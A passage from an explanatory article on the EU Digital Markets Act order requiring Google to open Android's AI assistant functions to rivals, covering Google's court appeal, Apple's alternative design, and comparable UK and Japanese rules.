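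ITIF adds that rivals are already succeeding without the measures. Samsung, for example, preloads Perplexity's assistant on its phones with its own wake phrase. A rival can therefore get deep access through a deal with a manufacturer, but that doesn't help a company without such a deal, or someone who installs an assistant on a phone they already own. The think tank's concern about battery life and memory is more practical, since several assistants working in the background would use more of both. Google's limits would have to be strict enough to prevent that without favouring Gemini.

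According to Daring Fireball, the most likely outcome is that Google builds everything and no major assistant uses it. Apple had to let other companies' browser engines (the software that displays web pages) run on iPhones in the EU, and no browser maker has released one. But connecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing Android apps to new functions should take less work than adapting a very large piece of software like a browser engine for one region.

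The blog post also predicts that Google will bring new AI features to the EU late or not at all. The prediction is credible because Apple has already done this with Siri AI on iPhones and iPads. Google would find it harder, though, to withdraw features that people already use.

### Google's court case

Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Google brought the case, T-639/26, on 28 September 2026. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also says Android is already open to other services. Gemini Nano is open in this way, but the functions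 that let an assistant act in other apps are less so.

A challenge doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep working towards the deadlines. It may have to meet them all before it gets a ruling. The General Court (2026) took at least two and a half years to decide two cases that Apple brought in 2023, giving judgment on 8 July 2026. At that pace, Google would get its ruling in 2029.

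The public can read what Google must do, but it isn't clear whether the Commission has published its full reasons. MLex's *EU gives Google DMA specifications on search, interoperability* (2026) carried a provisional public version of the specifications on the day of the announcement. On 22 July, *Keeping the Gate* described the reasoning as still to come. The Commission has since released more than 300 pages of reasoning for its separate decision on search data, and has promised to publish the equivalent for Android. That document should show how the Commission reconciles certification with what it told Apple.

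### Apple, Britain and Japan

Article 6(7) binds Apple too, but the Android decision doesn't. As of July the Commission had not issued a similar list of AI functions for the iPhone. Apple has challenged the 2025 decision on connected devices in the General Court, according to Digital Watch's *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling*, and says that applying the Android measures to iOS would be unlawful. Apple has also kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU, which leaves fewer functions to which rivals could demand equal access.

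Apple's response to the draft favors an alternative in which an outside assistant would send each request to a trusted agent built into the operating system. If ChatGPT needed a hotel confirmation number, for example, the agent could find the email and return only the number. A certified assistant on Android could search the stored data itself.

Apple's design would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, because the agent could refuse an unusual request even from a company whose requests it normally accepts. But every rival would depend on Apple's agent to interpret its requests correctly and carry them out well. The design would give the platform owner control over each request, whereas certification mostly gives it control over which companies get access.

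Britain and Japan have comparable laws, though neither lists AI functions as the Commission's decision does. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" for their mobile platforms. That status lets the authority impose requirements one at a time on the two companies, but it doesn't open any function by itself.

Japan's smartphone competition law, which came fully into force in December 2025, is closer to the DMA. It requires Apple and Google to let other companies' apps use operating system functions with the same performance as their own apps get. But it expressly allows restrictions that are necessary to protect cybersecurity, privacy or children, if no less restrictive measure would do. According to the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, the EU's legislators rejected a security exception of this kind.
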